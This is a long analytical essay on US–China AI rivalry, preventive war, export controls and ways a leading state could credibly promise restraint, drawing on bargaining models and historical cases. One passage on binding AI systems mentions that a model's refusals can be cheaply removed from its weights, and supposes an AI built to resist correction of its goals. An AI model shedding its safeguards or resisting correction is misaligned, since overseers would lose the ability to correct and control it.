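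In all these attacks by democracies, the target was much weaker and had no nuclear weapons, which is consistent with Schub's finding that lopsided pairs are the dangerous ones. Iraq, an autocracy, is a partial exception. In February 1991 it fired missiles towards Israel's reactor at Dimona, although Israel was widely believed to have nuclear weapons, but this was during a larger war and the missiles missed. No democracy has openly bombed the nuclear facilities of a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. If American leaders treat AI the same way, a small country with a dangerous AI project has much more to fear from them than China does, and China has more to fear from a cyberattack like Stuxnet than from bombers.

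Nuclear programmes are also easier targets than AI. Osirak was one building, and Iraq could not buy another reactor. China has many AI companies, and their engineers, published research and copies of their models would survive a strike that destroyed their largest data centres. To stop China from ever catching up, the United States would have to keep attacking or deny China something it can't replace.

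### Export controls as lock-in

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States could no longer settle for being a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips and had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the government restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the equipment to make them. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, by the technology analyst Paul Triolo in the Cairo Review, describes these controls as the defensive half of a strategy; the offensive half was to help American companies pursue AGI. Triolo calls the controls sweeping, unilateral and extraterritorial, and thinks both countries will lose from a race for AGI.

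Controls on technology can preserve a lead for a long time without war. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, whose lists included advanced computers. These restrictions were one reason, though not the main one, that Soviet computing fell far behind. The Soviet Union responded with a large campaign of espionage and smuggling.

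Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which argues that elected governments should be responsible for the most advanced AI, also argues that the United States might be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" if it closed the gaps in its export controls and stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models. The paper estimates that the lead is now several months. The longer lead would come mainly from computing power, because more chips let a company run more of the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

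Anthropic has a commercial interest here, because the same measures would hold back its Chinese competitors. But its evidence that chips are the bottleneck is fairly strong, since it includes complaints from executives at Chinese AI companies. It is less certain that the American government will keep the controls tight. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government got a quarter of the revenue. A lead that depends on steadily enforced export rules may not last through several presidents, particularly when American companies profit from weaker rules.

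The other way to hold the lead is to outbuild China. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) report that the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, or roughly 2% of US GDP. They argue that AI infrastructure will shape the balance of power and that democracies have "a narrow window to pull ahead". Anthropic also warns that the opportunity to lock in a lead may not last long. Both have peaceful measures in mind, but Groves and Matthews also reasoned that a country must act before its advantage disappears. A government that accepts this reasoning may find it harder to refuse stronger measures if the peaceful ones fail.

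### Whether the controls make a Chinese attack more likely

Anthropic thinks a large lead would be safer than a small one, because in a close race companies would hurry to release models without proper testing and governments would hesitate to regulate them. It also believes talks with China on AI safety would go best if the United States had a large advantage. Organski would have agreed that a wide gap is safer than a narrow one. But Anthropic's paper also says that democracies need a lead to "achieve favorable terms with authoritarian states", and unfavourable terms are what the declining state in Fearon's model fears.

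The numerical example can show how successful controls would affect each side. Suppose the two countries have even odds today and China's chance of winning will fall to 10% in the next period. In the period after that, it recovers to 50% if the controls fail but only to 20% if they work. For simplicity, assume that the declining side gets the whole benefit while the other makes concessions to avoid war, and that afterwards each side gets a share that matches its odds.

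| | Controls fail, China recovers to 50% | Controls work, China recovers to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| The United States, once ahead, fights at any cost below | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| China, before falling behind, fights at any cost below | 0 (it always waits) | 2.4 |

If the controls work, the United States is much less likely to attack because it no longer expects to lose most of its lead, but China is more likely to attack because it no longer expects to recover. If the controls fail, China only has to get through one bad period, as Stalin did, so it has no reason to fight.

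In the first column, China waits only if it expects the United States not to attack in the meantime. If war would cost the United States less than 3.5, it would attack while it had the advantage to prevent China from recovering. If China foresaw this, it could expect at most 1.9 from waiting and would rather fight now, while its odds were still even. The two states might therefore fight because each expected the other to act first, even though both could have accepted a temporary American lead. Nuclear weapons make this much less likely by raising the cost of war.

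The table leaves out several ways controls could affect China's decision, including one that concerns Taiwan. As long as China can buy the chips TSMC makes there, a war over the island would cut off its own supply as well as America's. The tighter the controls, the less China would lose if production stopped. Rendall and colleagues think that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

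The controls also affect what Chinese leaders think the United States wants. A Chinese official who hoped that Washington would use a lead with restraint has to explain why it is already using a smaller one to hold China back. But the controls work slowly and their effects are uncertain, so there is no single day on which China loses its chance, as there nearly was for Japan under the oil embargo. China can also respond by building its own chip industry. Four years after the first controls, it has retaliated with its own export restrictions and has not used force.

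Chinese companies stayed within months of the American ones throughout the period that record covers, so the controls have not yet locked in a lead. A two-year lead that was still growing would be a harder test, and might set off the escalating sabotage that *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts. According to that paper, the leading state could not easily protect itself by burying its data centres, because this would be very expensive and slow. China would also be able to see construction on that scale, and might conclude that its chance to interfere was ending.

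*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing, and its argument applies equally to an American attempt to make a lead permanent, since China would have the same reason to stop it by force. If Fearon is right that superintelligence would not bring a decisive military advantage, locking in the lead is less dangerous, but the United States also gains less from it.

The United States could also reduce its temptation to attack by making itself less vulnerable to a China that has caught up. Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy for protecting the AI industry that is meant neither to win the race to AGI nor to slow it down. It also includes preparing defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. In the example, such defences would raise the 0.45 per period that the United States expects after China catches up. They would reduce the American motive to attack without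 making China's future worse, which export controls can't do.

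## Whether the leader can make a believable promise of restraint

Better American defences would not reassure Chinese leaders who feared American dominance. Those leaders would have to believe, before the United States gained its lead, that it would treat China tolerably once ahead. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask what the United States could do to convince them. They define restraint as a decision not to threaten a rival's survival, even when AI systems would make it easy to do so.

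Such a promise is less than China would want. The United States could keep it and still use its lead to demand more on trade or Taiwan, and in Fearon's model such losses are enough to make a declining state fight. But governments will run much greater risks to avoid destruction than to avoid a bad bargain, so the promise would address China's worst fear. Patell and Guest think it would also serve American interests, because the United States would give up only the option of destroying its rivals in return for a lower risk of a very damaging war.

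### What a promise would have to cost

A government that planned to dominate China would promise restraint just as readily as one that intended to keep the promise, because both would want to avoid a preventive attack. Beijing can therefore learn very little from a bare promise. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and American planners have never relied on that promise.

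Patell and Guest therefore concentrate on promises backed by costs, which they sort into four kinds using a scheme by Kai Quek:

| Kind of cost | Example | If the United States keeps its word | If it breaks its word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A public pledge that voters would enforce | Pays nothing | Pays |
| Sunk | Money spent now to show good faith | Has already paid | Has already paid |
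| Installment | A programme with running costs for years | Pays | Pays |
| Reducible | A deposit held by someone else | Gets it back | Loses it |

A numerical example shows why only two of these can work. Suppose each country would lose 20 in a preventive war. If the American government used a decisive strategic advantage to destroy China as an independent power, China would lose 100. An aggressive American government would gain 80 from this, while a restrained one would gain nothing.

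To avoid the war, a restrained government would accept sunk costs of up to 20. An aggressive one would accept up to 100, because peace would save it 20 and also give it the chance to gain 80 later. The aggressive government would match any sunk cost the restrained one accepted, so the autocracy couldn't use sunk costs to tell them apart. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

Tying hands and reducible costs can work because they make it more expensive to break the promise than to keep it. In the example, the penalty would have to be at least 80. That would hold back even an aggressive government, although China still wouldn't know which kind it was dealing with, since both would accept the penalty to avoid a war. (The exception is an aggressive government so afraid of leaving its advantage unused that it would rather fight at once.)

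Governments usually commit themselves by making a promise in public, so that voters and other countries will punish them for breaking it. Political scientists call this punishment an audience cost. It is unlikely to come anywhere near 80. American voters may not mind a broken promise to a foreign adversary, especially if breaking it seemed to benefit the United States. Other countries punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, which would hardly matter to a state that no longer needed them. Patell and Guest think some cost would remain, because the United States might rather be a beacon of prosperity than a tyrant. That preference might well restrain many presidents, but Beijing would be relying on it for its survival.

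### Changes in power and in intentions

Patell and Guest identify two reasons a promise that looks solid today might not hold once the United States had its advantage. They call one the power shift problem. A trillion dollars is about 3% of American annual output now. If AI made the economy ten times larger, it would be 0.3%, and a government would barely notice losing that much by breaking a promise. The same growth would also increase what the government could gain by breaking it.

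The other problem, called type shift, is that intentions can change. A new president may have different aims, and the current president's aims may change once dominance is within reach. In the example, China does better to wait only if it thinks its chance of being destroyed is below 20%, which is its loss from war divided by its loss from destruction. Suppose China were sure that the current president was restrained, but thought each successor had an 11% chance of being aggressive. Two changes of president would push the total risk above 20%. A large enough penalty would restrain even an aggressive successor, so changing intentions matter most when a shift in power has already made the penalty too small.

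Both problems look worst if China is certain that the United States will get a decisive strategic advantage. Real Chinese leaders would have doubts. If they see a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 60% chance that the United States would get it if it is, they face a 30% risk of being at America's mercy. They would do better to wait even if they thought an American government with that power would be 65% likely to use it to destroy them. At 80%, they would attack, but measures that lowered their estimate to 60% would change their minds. Leaders who put the chance at 60% are still deeply suspicious of Washington, which is why Patell and Guest think modest measures could be enough.

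The promise might not have to last forever. If China expected to catch up eventually, it would need to trust the United States only until then.

This is the most persuasive part of their case, but the doubts that make restraint easier would probably shrink as American systems improved. Promises would be easiest to make believable now, when few officials in either capital feel a need for them, and hardest once the danger was obvious.

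### Ways to bind a much stronger state

The United States could avoid relying on anyone's good intentions by making abuse impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build AI systems that cannot design decisive weapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks, or that refuse to do so no matter who asks. China would then not have to fear that a new president would abuse them.

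Nobody knows how to build such a system reliably, and China would struggle to check that the United States had done it. Chinese inspectors would need to confirm that the known American systems had the promised limits and that no secret data centre was training one without them. Even an honest inspection's findings could soon be out of date, because anyone who holds a model's file can remove its refusals at little expense.

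The limits would also have to cover much more than weapons. An AI that only did ordinary science might invent something that people could turn into a weapon, and an AI that helped build its successor might help build one with no limits at all. A system designed to preserve its rules through every later generation would solve that last problem, but it would also preserve any mistakes in them. Safety researchers generally want to be able to correct an AI's goals, and this system would be built to prevent that.

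A deposit that the United States would lose if it attacked China is easier to imagine. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place a large number of AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host would seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked. Because the United States could keep using the chips, it could leave them there indefinitely. If the deposit had a fixed return date, an aggressive government would just wait to get it back before attacking.

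The deposit would have to keep growing, though. If the world's stock of AI computing power continues to grow 3.3-fold a year, a deposit equal to 10% of America's AI computing power today would equal about 3% in a year and 1% in two. The host would also have to be willing to defy the United States when American power was greatest. American forces might try to recover the chips, but they would have to do so while attacking China, which is harder than attacking China alone.

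Patell and Guest also consider weapons that work only in defence, an idea they take from the engineer Eric Drexler. For example, a missile might disable itself if it crossed into Chinese airspace. Nuclear weapons already have electronic locks against unauthorised use, but those constrain individual officers, not the government that holds the codes. To reassure China, defence-only weapons would have to make up most of the American arsenal, and each side would look for ways to fool their locks. A lock based on location would be harder to fool than one based on who attacked first, because a weapon can detect its location much more easily than it can detect who started a war.

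Another possibility is an automatic penalty, such as a switch that cuts power to military data centres after an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran contained a milder version. If a participant reported serious violations, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month. So automatic penalties can work, but this one fell on a country that others could already punish. A switch inside the American military would also be dangerous if China learned how to trigger it.

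### What the United States could do now

Patell and Guest also describe measures that need no new technology or only modest advances. They don't expect any one of these to be enough, but think several together might be.

| Proposal | What exists |
|---|---|
| Regular talks with China on how each side would use powerful AI | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons |
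| A rule to respect other countries' sovereignty, written into the documents that set out how AI models should behave | OpenAI and Anthropic publish such documents, but the sovereignty rule is only a proposal |
| Chips that prevent a system from having certain capabilities | Early research, which its designers expected to take several years |
| More oversight of secret weapons that AI helped to design | The law lets the Pentagon limit reports on some programmes to a handful of members and staff of Congress |
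| Consulting Congress before a first strike | Members introduced bills in 2014, 2021 and 2023, and none became law |
| Promoting officials with a record of caution about force | No policy |

The proposals on war powers are the most practical, but an AI attack could easily fall outside them. Presidents already claim the right to order limited strikes without asking Congress. The Obama administration argued that bombing Libya in 2011 did not count as "hostilities", and the Trump administration said it needed no approval to bomb Iran in 2025. The 2014 bill would have covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An AI-run attack on China's nuclear command might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. The president could also order it as a covert action and initially tell as few as eight members of Congress. A useful law would have to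 cover attacks that are brief or involve no soldiers, as well as covert actions.

Some of these steps could backfire. If the Pentagon suddenly announced new rules for weapons designed by AI, Chinese analysts might conclude that it would soon have such weapons. Patell and Guest think the benefit probably outweighs this risk, since the rules would be only weak evidence of a decisive weapon.

A sovereignty rule for AI models also depends on the private companies that build them. Chinese leaders may not distinguish much between these companies and the US government. Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, as an extension of American state power. A company's promises are therefore more relevant to Beijing than they might seem, but Beijing could also mistake a company's boasts for government policy.

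Official American statements mostly make a promise of restraint harder to believe. Quaranto, in the University of Notre Dame's *Peace Policy*, notes that in January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced a strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance". The administration's National Security Strategy, quoted by CSIS, says AI "will decide the future of military power". In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller warns that foreign audiences can almost always find words or actions that confirm what they already suspect, and that reputations change slowly. One speech about dominance could therefore undo much quiet reassurance. Mueller advises a leading state not to oversell what AGI could do in war, but AI companies want to impress investors and are heard on the subject far more than the government is.

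### Whether democracies keep their promises

Many political scientists have argued that democracies make more reliable promises than autocracies. Charles Lipson's *Reliable Partners* (2003) gives several reasons: outsiders can follow a democracy's debates, constitutional procedures make its commitments slow to reverse, power passes between leaders in an orderly way, and voters can punish a leader who breaks the country's word.

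Kurt Taylor Gaubatz found in 1996 that alliances between democracies last longer than other alliances. In a 2003 study of wars between 1816 and 1944, Brett Ashley Leeds found that democracies were less likely than other states to break their alliance commitments when war came. But in Gaubatz's data, alliances between a democracy and a non-democracy did not last longer, so democracies' greater reliability may not extend to an American promise to China.

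Leeds's other findings are more worrying. States were more likely to break an alliance if their power or political institutions had changed since they made it, which closely matches the two problems Patell and Guest describe. Major powers also broke their commitments more often than minor ones, probably because they had less to fear. A United States with a decisive AI lead would have less to fear than any major power in Leeds's data.

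The usual counterargument is that democracies change leaders often. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch argued in 2004 that democracies may be less reliable allies, because majorities shift and a new government may not want to honour its predecessor's promises. But Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel found in 2009 that when a new leader came to power with a different base of support, autocracies became more likely to violate their alliances, while democracies did not.

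That result should reassure an American ally more than an American adversary. Barack Obama agreed the nuclear deal with Iran in 2015, and Donald Trump left it in 2018 while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's weapons programmes in 2003 in return for better relations with the West, and in 2011 American and European aircraft helped rebels overthrow him. North Korean officials have cited Libya ever since as a reason to keep their own weapons. But an alliance is not always enough either. In January 2025 Trump declined to rule out using force to take Greenland from Denmark, a NATO member.

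Autocracies may face audience costs too. Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that many autocrats who back down risk being removed by the party officials or generals around them. She found that threats from most kinds of autocracy were about as believable as threats from democracies. The exceptions included regimes in which one person controls the elite. China under collective leadership would have been a fairly clear case of an autocracy that could bind itself, but Xi has weakened the colleagues who might have punished him. This matters because a bargain over AI would also need Chinese promises, such as a promise not to sabotage American laboratories.

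Almost all of this evidence concerns threats and alliances. A government that honours an alliance accepts a loss to help a friend, and it usually expects to need friends again. Keeping a promise of restraint instead means giving up a gain to spare an enemy that can no longer hurt it. States also tend to sign only the alliances they expect to keep, so their record looks better than it would if they had to make promises they might later regret.

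The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a closer test. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to build almost no missile defences, so that each would stay vulnerable to the other. The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States could have ignored a much weaker Russia, but it stayed in the treaty for another ten years. A new president, George W. Bush, then gave the six months' notice the treaty required, and the United States left in June 2002.

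An optimist can point out that the United States kept its promise for a decade after power had shifted, then withdrew legally and openly. A decade might be long enough for China to catch up. But Russia still had thousands of nuclear warheads, so the United States gained little by leaving and risked a good deal if relations collapsed. No democracy has ever had to keep a promise to a rival it could destroy without fear of retaliation. The United States came close when it had a nuclear monopoly, but Truman had never promised not to use the bomb.

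The evidence gives China some reason to prefer an American lead to a dictatorship's, but not enough reason to rely on an American promise alone.

### Giving away or limiting the new strength

Another remedy is to make the shift in power smaller. European powers once did this by allowing their rivals matching gains, a practice known as compensation. When Russia's victories over the Ottoman Empire alarmed Austria in the early 1770s, Russia, Austria and Prussia avoided a war among themselves by each taking a piece of Poland, which had no say.

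Promises of restraint are meant to change what the stronger state does with its added power, without reducing the shift in power itself. Compensation instead reduces the rising state's future chance of winning a war, p₂ in Fearon's model. In the original example, the United States would have to give up enough strength to keep that chance at about 56% instead of 90%. Powell's version allows a larger rise, but if war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the United States would still have to forgo a large part of its lead.

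To bring China up to a third of the computing power held by the five largest American owners, those companies would have to hand over about a fifth of theirs, by Epoch AI's count. American policy is to keep computing power from China, and it is hard to imagine a president who could reverse that policy so far.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller mentions joint AI development and technology exchanges between American and Chinese companies as possible ways to reassure Beijing. He adds that rewards work best when the benefits continue for as long as the other side behaves well. Such rewards can help keep China to its side of a bargain, but they do not assure China that the United States will keep to its own. If Chinese companies came to depend on American models that Washington could switch off, China would be weaker than before. A copy of the trained model would reassure China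 much more because the United States could never take it back. For the same reason, few Americans would agree to hand it over, and Mueller notes that shared technology can also make a rival better at attacking.

He also raises the possibility of deliberately leaving American AI facilities open to attack, so that China could punish a broken promise. Mutual vulnerability worked in the nuclear case mainly because nobody could build a good missile defence, not because either side wanted to be vulnerable. Such vulnerability would be hard to reproduce on purpose. Private companies own most of the facilities, and many sites duplicate one another, so China might not believe that it could do enough damage.

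Limits would be easier to accept than transfers, but the two sides would have to be able to check them. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the same collection that AI is in an arms-control "dead zone" because civilian and military systems are often identical, so inspectors could not check the military ones without seeing a country's commercial and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI recognisable, perhaps with special hardware or digital watermarks. Companies would have a reason to join if members got access to government contracts and rich markets. This could make it possible to limit AI in weapons, but it would do less to limit civilian models that design new weapons, which are the main source of fears of a decisive advantage.

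### Mutual pledges and staying even

Mazarr instead expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps over a long period, and to help much more in some fields than in others, so no single moment would give one country complete dominance. His alternative to threats of sabotage, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, combines formal pledges between countries not to attack each other's AI with good intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and protection for AI facilities and society in general.

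India and Pakistan made a pledge of this kind in 1988, when they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992, and neither has openly attacked a listed site despite several armed clashes. Both have nuclear weapons and would have hesitated anyway, so the agreement may deserve only part of the credit. The United States and China could easily draw up a similar list of large data centres, and attacking one would then at least mean breaking an explicit promise.

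In the models, mutual pledges work by reducing each side's fear of being struck first, which gives it less reason to hurry. The pledges do not affect a shift in power. The most important pledge would come from the declining state, which would have the strongest reason to break it. Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem.

Staying even, by contrast, would remove the shift. But Mazarr is advising the United States, which is already ahead. For his advice to calm Beijing, China would have to stay close too, and Washington would have to tolerate that. If he is right that progress will be gradual and uneven, China may keep up without American help. If AI begins to accelerate its own development, staying even would require the United States to hold back or share, which brings back all the difficulties of compensation.

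### Riding out an attack

The Rideout strategy, Frelinger and Mueller's plan to protect the AI industry and counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, does not require Beijing to believe any promises. It is modeled on the Cold War, when both superpowers put missiles in hardened silos and on submarines so that neither could gain by striking first. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however the race turns out and to leave future leaders as many options as possible.

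Better protection lowers the value of attacking now but doesn't change China's future prospects. In the earlier example, sabotage with a 30% chance of preventing an American lead was worth 6 to China. If better protection cut that chance to 5%, sabotage would be worth only 1. That might deter a missile strike, which could bring China heavy losses, but not necessarily hacking. As Mueller points out in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, an attack that will probably fail is still worth trying if the attacker has almost nothing to lose. Protection therefore has to come with a reliable way to identify the attacker, so that sabotage carries some risk.

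Protection also works better alongside restraint than alone. If restraint halved the loss that China expected, from 20 to 10, and protection cut the chance of successful sabotage from 30% to 10%, the value of an attack would fall from 6 to 1. Neither measure would have to work especially well. They conflict only if the United States tries to reassure China by staying vulnerable to sabotage.

Resilience is the only one of these remedies that the United States could begin alone and that would remain useful if relations with China improved or AGI never arrived. It is also expensive, and the costs come before the benefits. A half-protected industry may be little better than an unprotected one, because an attacker can choose the weakest point. American AI companies own most of what needs protecting, but spare capacity and strict security would slow them down, so they are unlikely to do enough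 unless the government pays or compels them.

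## What democratic peace theory says about either side's incentive

Democratic peace theory gives Chinese leaders who doubt American promises little reason to be reassured by American democracy. It offers almost no grounds for expecting China to accept an American lead, and only modest grounds for expecting the United States not to use force to keep one.

The core finding does not cover a democracy and an autocracy, such as the United States and China. Most researchers think that democracies go to war about as often as other states. Rummel disagreed in a 1983 study, and later argued that even the research behind the consensus, read carefully, shows that democracies are the most peaceful kind of regime. Even if Rummel is right, China would still have a motive for a preventive attack.

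### Why a peaceful leader would still be a threat

Fearon's model applies to democracies and autocracies alike. Fearon left out wars in which leaders benefit while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, although he thought these very important in practice. Democracy can therefore change the result only by changing the model's inputs, for example by making war more harmful to the person who orders it.

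In the model, the declining state fears worse terms, which a rising democracy could impose without ever starting a war.

Taiwan shows how this could happen. China's threat to use force if Taiwan formally declares independence helps keep Taiwan from doing so. Suppose Beijing values control of the island at 100 and would lose 15 by fighting for it. With a 20% chance of winning, a war is worth 5 to Beijing, slightly more than the 0 it gets from letting Taiwan go, so the threat is believable. If American AI cut that chance to 10%, a war would be worth −5 and the threat would no longer be believable. Taiwan could then declare independence, and China would lose something it cares about deeply without the United States attacking anyone.

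Democracies do not reliably refrain from attacking autocracies. If the United States did, Beijing would at least not have to fear the overthrow of the Communist Party by force.

### What might still restrain Beijing

One explanation for the democratic peace is that democracies settle disputes at home by compromise and expect other democracies to do the same abroad. Both sides must hold this expectation, and neither Washington nor Beijing holds it about the other. Chinese leaders have warned since Mao's time about "peaceful evolution", meaning Western attempts to bring down communist governments through influence rather than war. Michael Doyle argued in 1983 that the trust between liberal states comes with suspicion of governments that do not rest on their people's consent. If so, the norms that keep democracies at peace with each other could make a dispute with China worse.

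Open institutions are a more promising source of reassurance. The political scientist Kenneth Schultz argued that an opposition party will often expose a government's bluff, so a democracy's threats are more informative when the opposition supports them. In 1999 he found that states were less likely to resist threats from democracies. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser challenged this finding in 2012 because many cases in the usual data contained no clear threat. Using better data, they found no advantage for democracies.

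Even if Schultz is right, Chinese analysts who follow a debate in Congress can learn only what the current Congress wants, not what a later government would do with a much larger advantage.

The explanation that applies most directly to an autocracy concerns what happens to its leader. Alexandre Debs and Hein Goemans argued in 2010 that leaders make concessions more readily when the outcome of a dispute has little effect on whether they stay in office and when losing office is not too terrible. Both conditions are more common in democracies, and an autocrat who loses office is much more likely than a democratic leader to end up in exile, in prison or dead.

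This could make a bad peace look worse to Xi Jinping than to China as a whole. In the earlier illustration, China's leaders valued their position at 100 and would accept up to a 10% risk of nuclear war to avoid losing 10 under an American lead. Suppose the top leader also values staying in power at 50, and thinks giving way to Washington would add 40 percentage points to the chance that his colleagues overthrow him. He would then expect to lose 30 out of 150 by waiting, 10 from the American lead and 20 from the added risk of overthrow, so he would accept up to a 20% risk of nuclear war.

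A failed attack could also bring an autocrat down, which gives him a reason not to attack. Censorship can make a concession safer by letting him present it at home as a victory. Amodei hopes democracies would open channels of information into autocracies, but those channels would be doubly threatening to an autocrat because they would also remove one of the tools that let him back down and survive.

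### Schweller's claim

The best-known argument that the leading side would hold back is Randall Schweller's *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992), which examines what dominant powers did when a challenger was catching up. Schweller concluded that declining authoritarian powers had preferred preventive war and that no democracy had ever started one. Depending on the challenger's type of government, democracies had accommodated it, formed defensive alliances or built up their own strength.

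He gave several reasons for this. Voters bear the burden of a war, and they are reluctant to accept it for protection against a danger that may never arrive. A preventive war also requires an army built to attack, and democracies have often been unwilling to raise one in peacetime. Many of their citizens think it wrong to attack a country that has done nothing yet. Stanley Baldwin, the British prime minister, told Parliament that if he had campaigned for rearmament against Germany in 1935, nothing would have made his defeat in the election more certain. In March 1936 German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland, and neither Britain nor France attacked.

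If the United States were ahead in AI but expected China to catch up, its situation would be close to the one Schweller studied. On his account, it would look for allies and build up its strength. Amodei's coalition and heavy American spending on computing clusters fit that prediction.

Schweller, though, thought that democratic opinion and institutions work against preventive war only when the opponent is strong. Consistent with this, Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found in *Democracies at War* (2002) that democracies had won 93% of the wars they started since 1816. They attributed this partly to the caution of elected leaders, who expect voters to punish a defeat and so choose wars they can win. An AI lead large enough to make victory look easy would remove the reason for that caution. China would then still count as a strong opponent because of its nuclear weapons, so American restraint would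 depend more on those weapons than on American democracy.

AI could weaken some of the other restraints. Kant expected citizens to hesitate over war because they would have to fight and pay for it. A cyberattack on a Chinese training run would need no conscripts, no large army and perhaps no vote in Congress. Jonathan Caverley argued in *Democratic Militarism* (2014) that ordinary voters may favour the use of force when expensive weapons replace soldiers and richer taxpayers pay for them. Military AI could greatly strengthen this effect.

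Even if no democracy had ever started a preventive war, that would be limited evidence that democracies avoid them, because great powers rarely overtake one another and few of the declining ones have been democracies. If democracies had had ten clear opportunities to start a preventive war and had taken none, the true rate at which they take such opportunities could still be as high as about one in four.

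Schweller's finding about autocracies is quoted less often and is less comforting, since China would be a declining autocracy if the United States pulled ahead. But he was writing about dominant powers, and Levy notes that weaker states rarely start preventive wars against stronger rivals whose advantage is growing. Japan in 1941 was an important exception.

### Levy on elections and time

In *Preventive War and Democratic Politics*, Levy (2008) disputed Schweller's claim, and he later called it too strong. He accepts that democracies may be less likely than other states to fight preventive wars, but regards this as a hypothesis that still needs testing. American leaders used popular fear of an Iraqi nuclear weapon to justify the wars of 1991 and especially 2003, so public opinion can also help a president who wants to fight.

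The Rhineland is also weaker evidence than it looks. Levy and Norrin Ripsman found that British leaders expected Germany's military advantage to be temporary, and that this was the critical reason for appeasement. In any of the bargaining models, a government that expected this would do better to wait, whether or not it faced voters. Scott Silverstone gives more weight to domestic politics, arguing that Britain and France feared an attack would divide their own people and leave a postwar order that few would accept as legitimate.

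Levy's most useful argument for restraint is that an elected leader suffers the political damage of a war immediately but can leave the consequences of waiting to a successor. The strategist Bernard Brodie thought it very out of character for politicians to risk everything now for a speculative gain in the distant future.

The bargaining example shows how large this effect might be. With a discount factor of 0.9, the United States would fight if it expected its lead to vanish in the next period and its losses from war were below 3.5. This assumes that China would later take only a share that matched its odds of winning. A president who expected to leave office soon might value the next period at 0.6 of the present one. The limit would then fall to 0.5, so almost any serious war would seem too damaging to fight.

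But this restraint depends on the decline being slow. If China could erase an American lead within a year or two, the same president would have to face the consequences. Levy also cites psychological research finding that people take larger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, and that political leaders take excessive risks to keep what they have. If so, a president might take larger risks to keep an AI lead than to gain one.

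### Israel in 1956

Of the cases that predate Schweller's article, Israel's attack on Egypt is the hardest to reconcile with his argument. In September 1955 Egypt announced that it would buy Soviet weapons through Czechoslovakia, including about 200 aircraft and more than 200 tanks. Israeli leaders expected the purchase to turn the military balance against them once Egyptian soldiers learned to use the weapons.

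*Democracy and Preventive War* (Levy and Gochal 2001) examines how far Israel's fear of Egypt's growing military power led to the 1956 Sinai Campaign. According to Levy's later summary, Israel's motive was stronger because its leaders believed a second round of the 1948 war was inevitable and had failed to get comparable weapons from France or the United States. Both conditions could also apply to AI.

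The Israeli cabinet did restrain Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion at first. In December 1955 it rejected his plan to seize the Straits of Tiran. In October 1956 he arranged a joint attack with Britain and France at a secret meeting outside Paris, and he told the full cabinet only the day before the war began. Israel attacked Egyptian forces in the Sinai on 29 October, and the British and French air forces joined two days later (Golani 2010, *The Sinai War and Suez Crisis, 1956-7*). Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, later told Parliament that his government had not known in advance of the Israeli attack. Because the plan was secret, voters in the three democracies could not object to it before the war began.

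It is less clear whether this was a preventive war. France had begun to send Israel large numbers of tanks and aircraft that summer, so the military balance was already improving for Israel. Israel also wanted to end raids from Gaza and reopen the Straits of Tiran to its ships. Levy uses this case, which he studied with Gochal, to show why the label "preventive war" can mislead, since the preventive motive may have been necessary but not sufficient. *The domestic sources of Israel's decision to launch the 1956 Sinai campaign* (2015) attributes the war just as much to domestic politics. A severe economic crisis after mass immigration had brought together Ben-Gurion, his party's bosses and the army, who each saw war as a way to advance their own aims.

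Schweller could fairly answer that Israel was not a declining great power. But the case shows that an elected government can act on preventive reasoning, hide its plans and find political advantages in a war. It is a poor guide to how the United States would treat China, because Egypt had no nuclear weapons.

### How unusual preventive thinking has been

In *Preventive War and U.S. Foreign Policy* (2007), the historian Marc Trachtenberg disputed the idea that preventive war was foreign to American policy before George W. Bush. He found that officials took preventive arguments seriously before Pearl Harbor, in the early Cold War, and again over the Chinese and North Korean nuclear programmes. *Historical Trends on Preemption* suggests that people tend to repress memories of such episodes, partly to protect the reputation of democracies.

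Trachtenberg's evidence is mostly about considering a war, which is very different from starting one. But it counts against the idea that a deep democratic aversion to preventive war restrained American presidents. Such an aversion would probably survive the arrival of AI.

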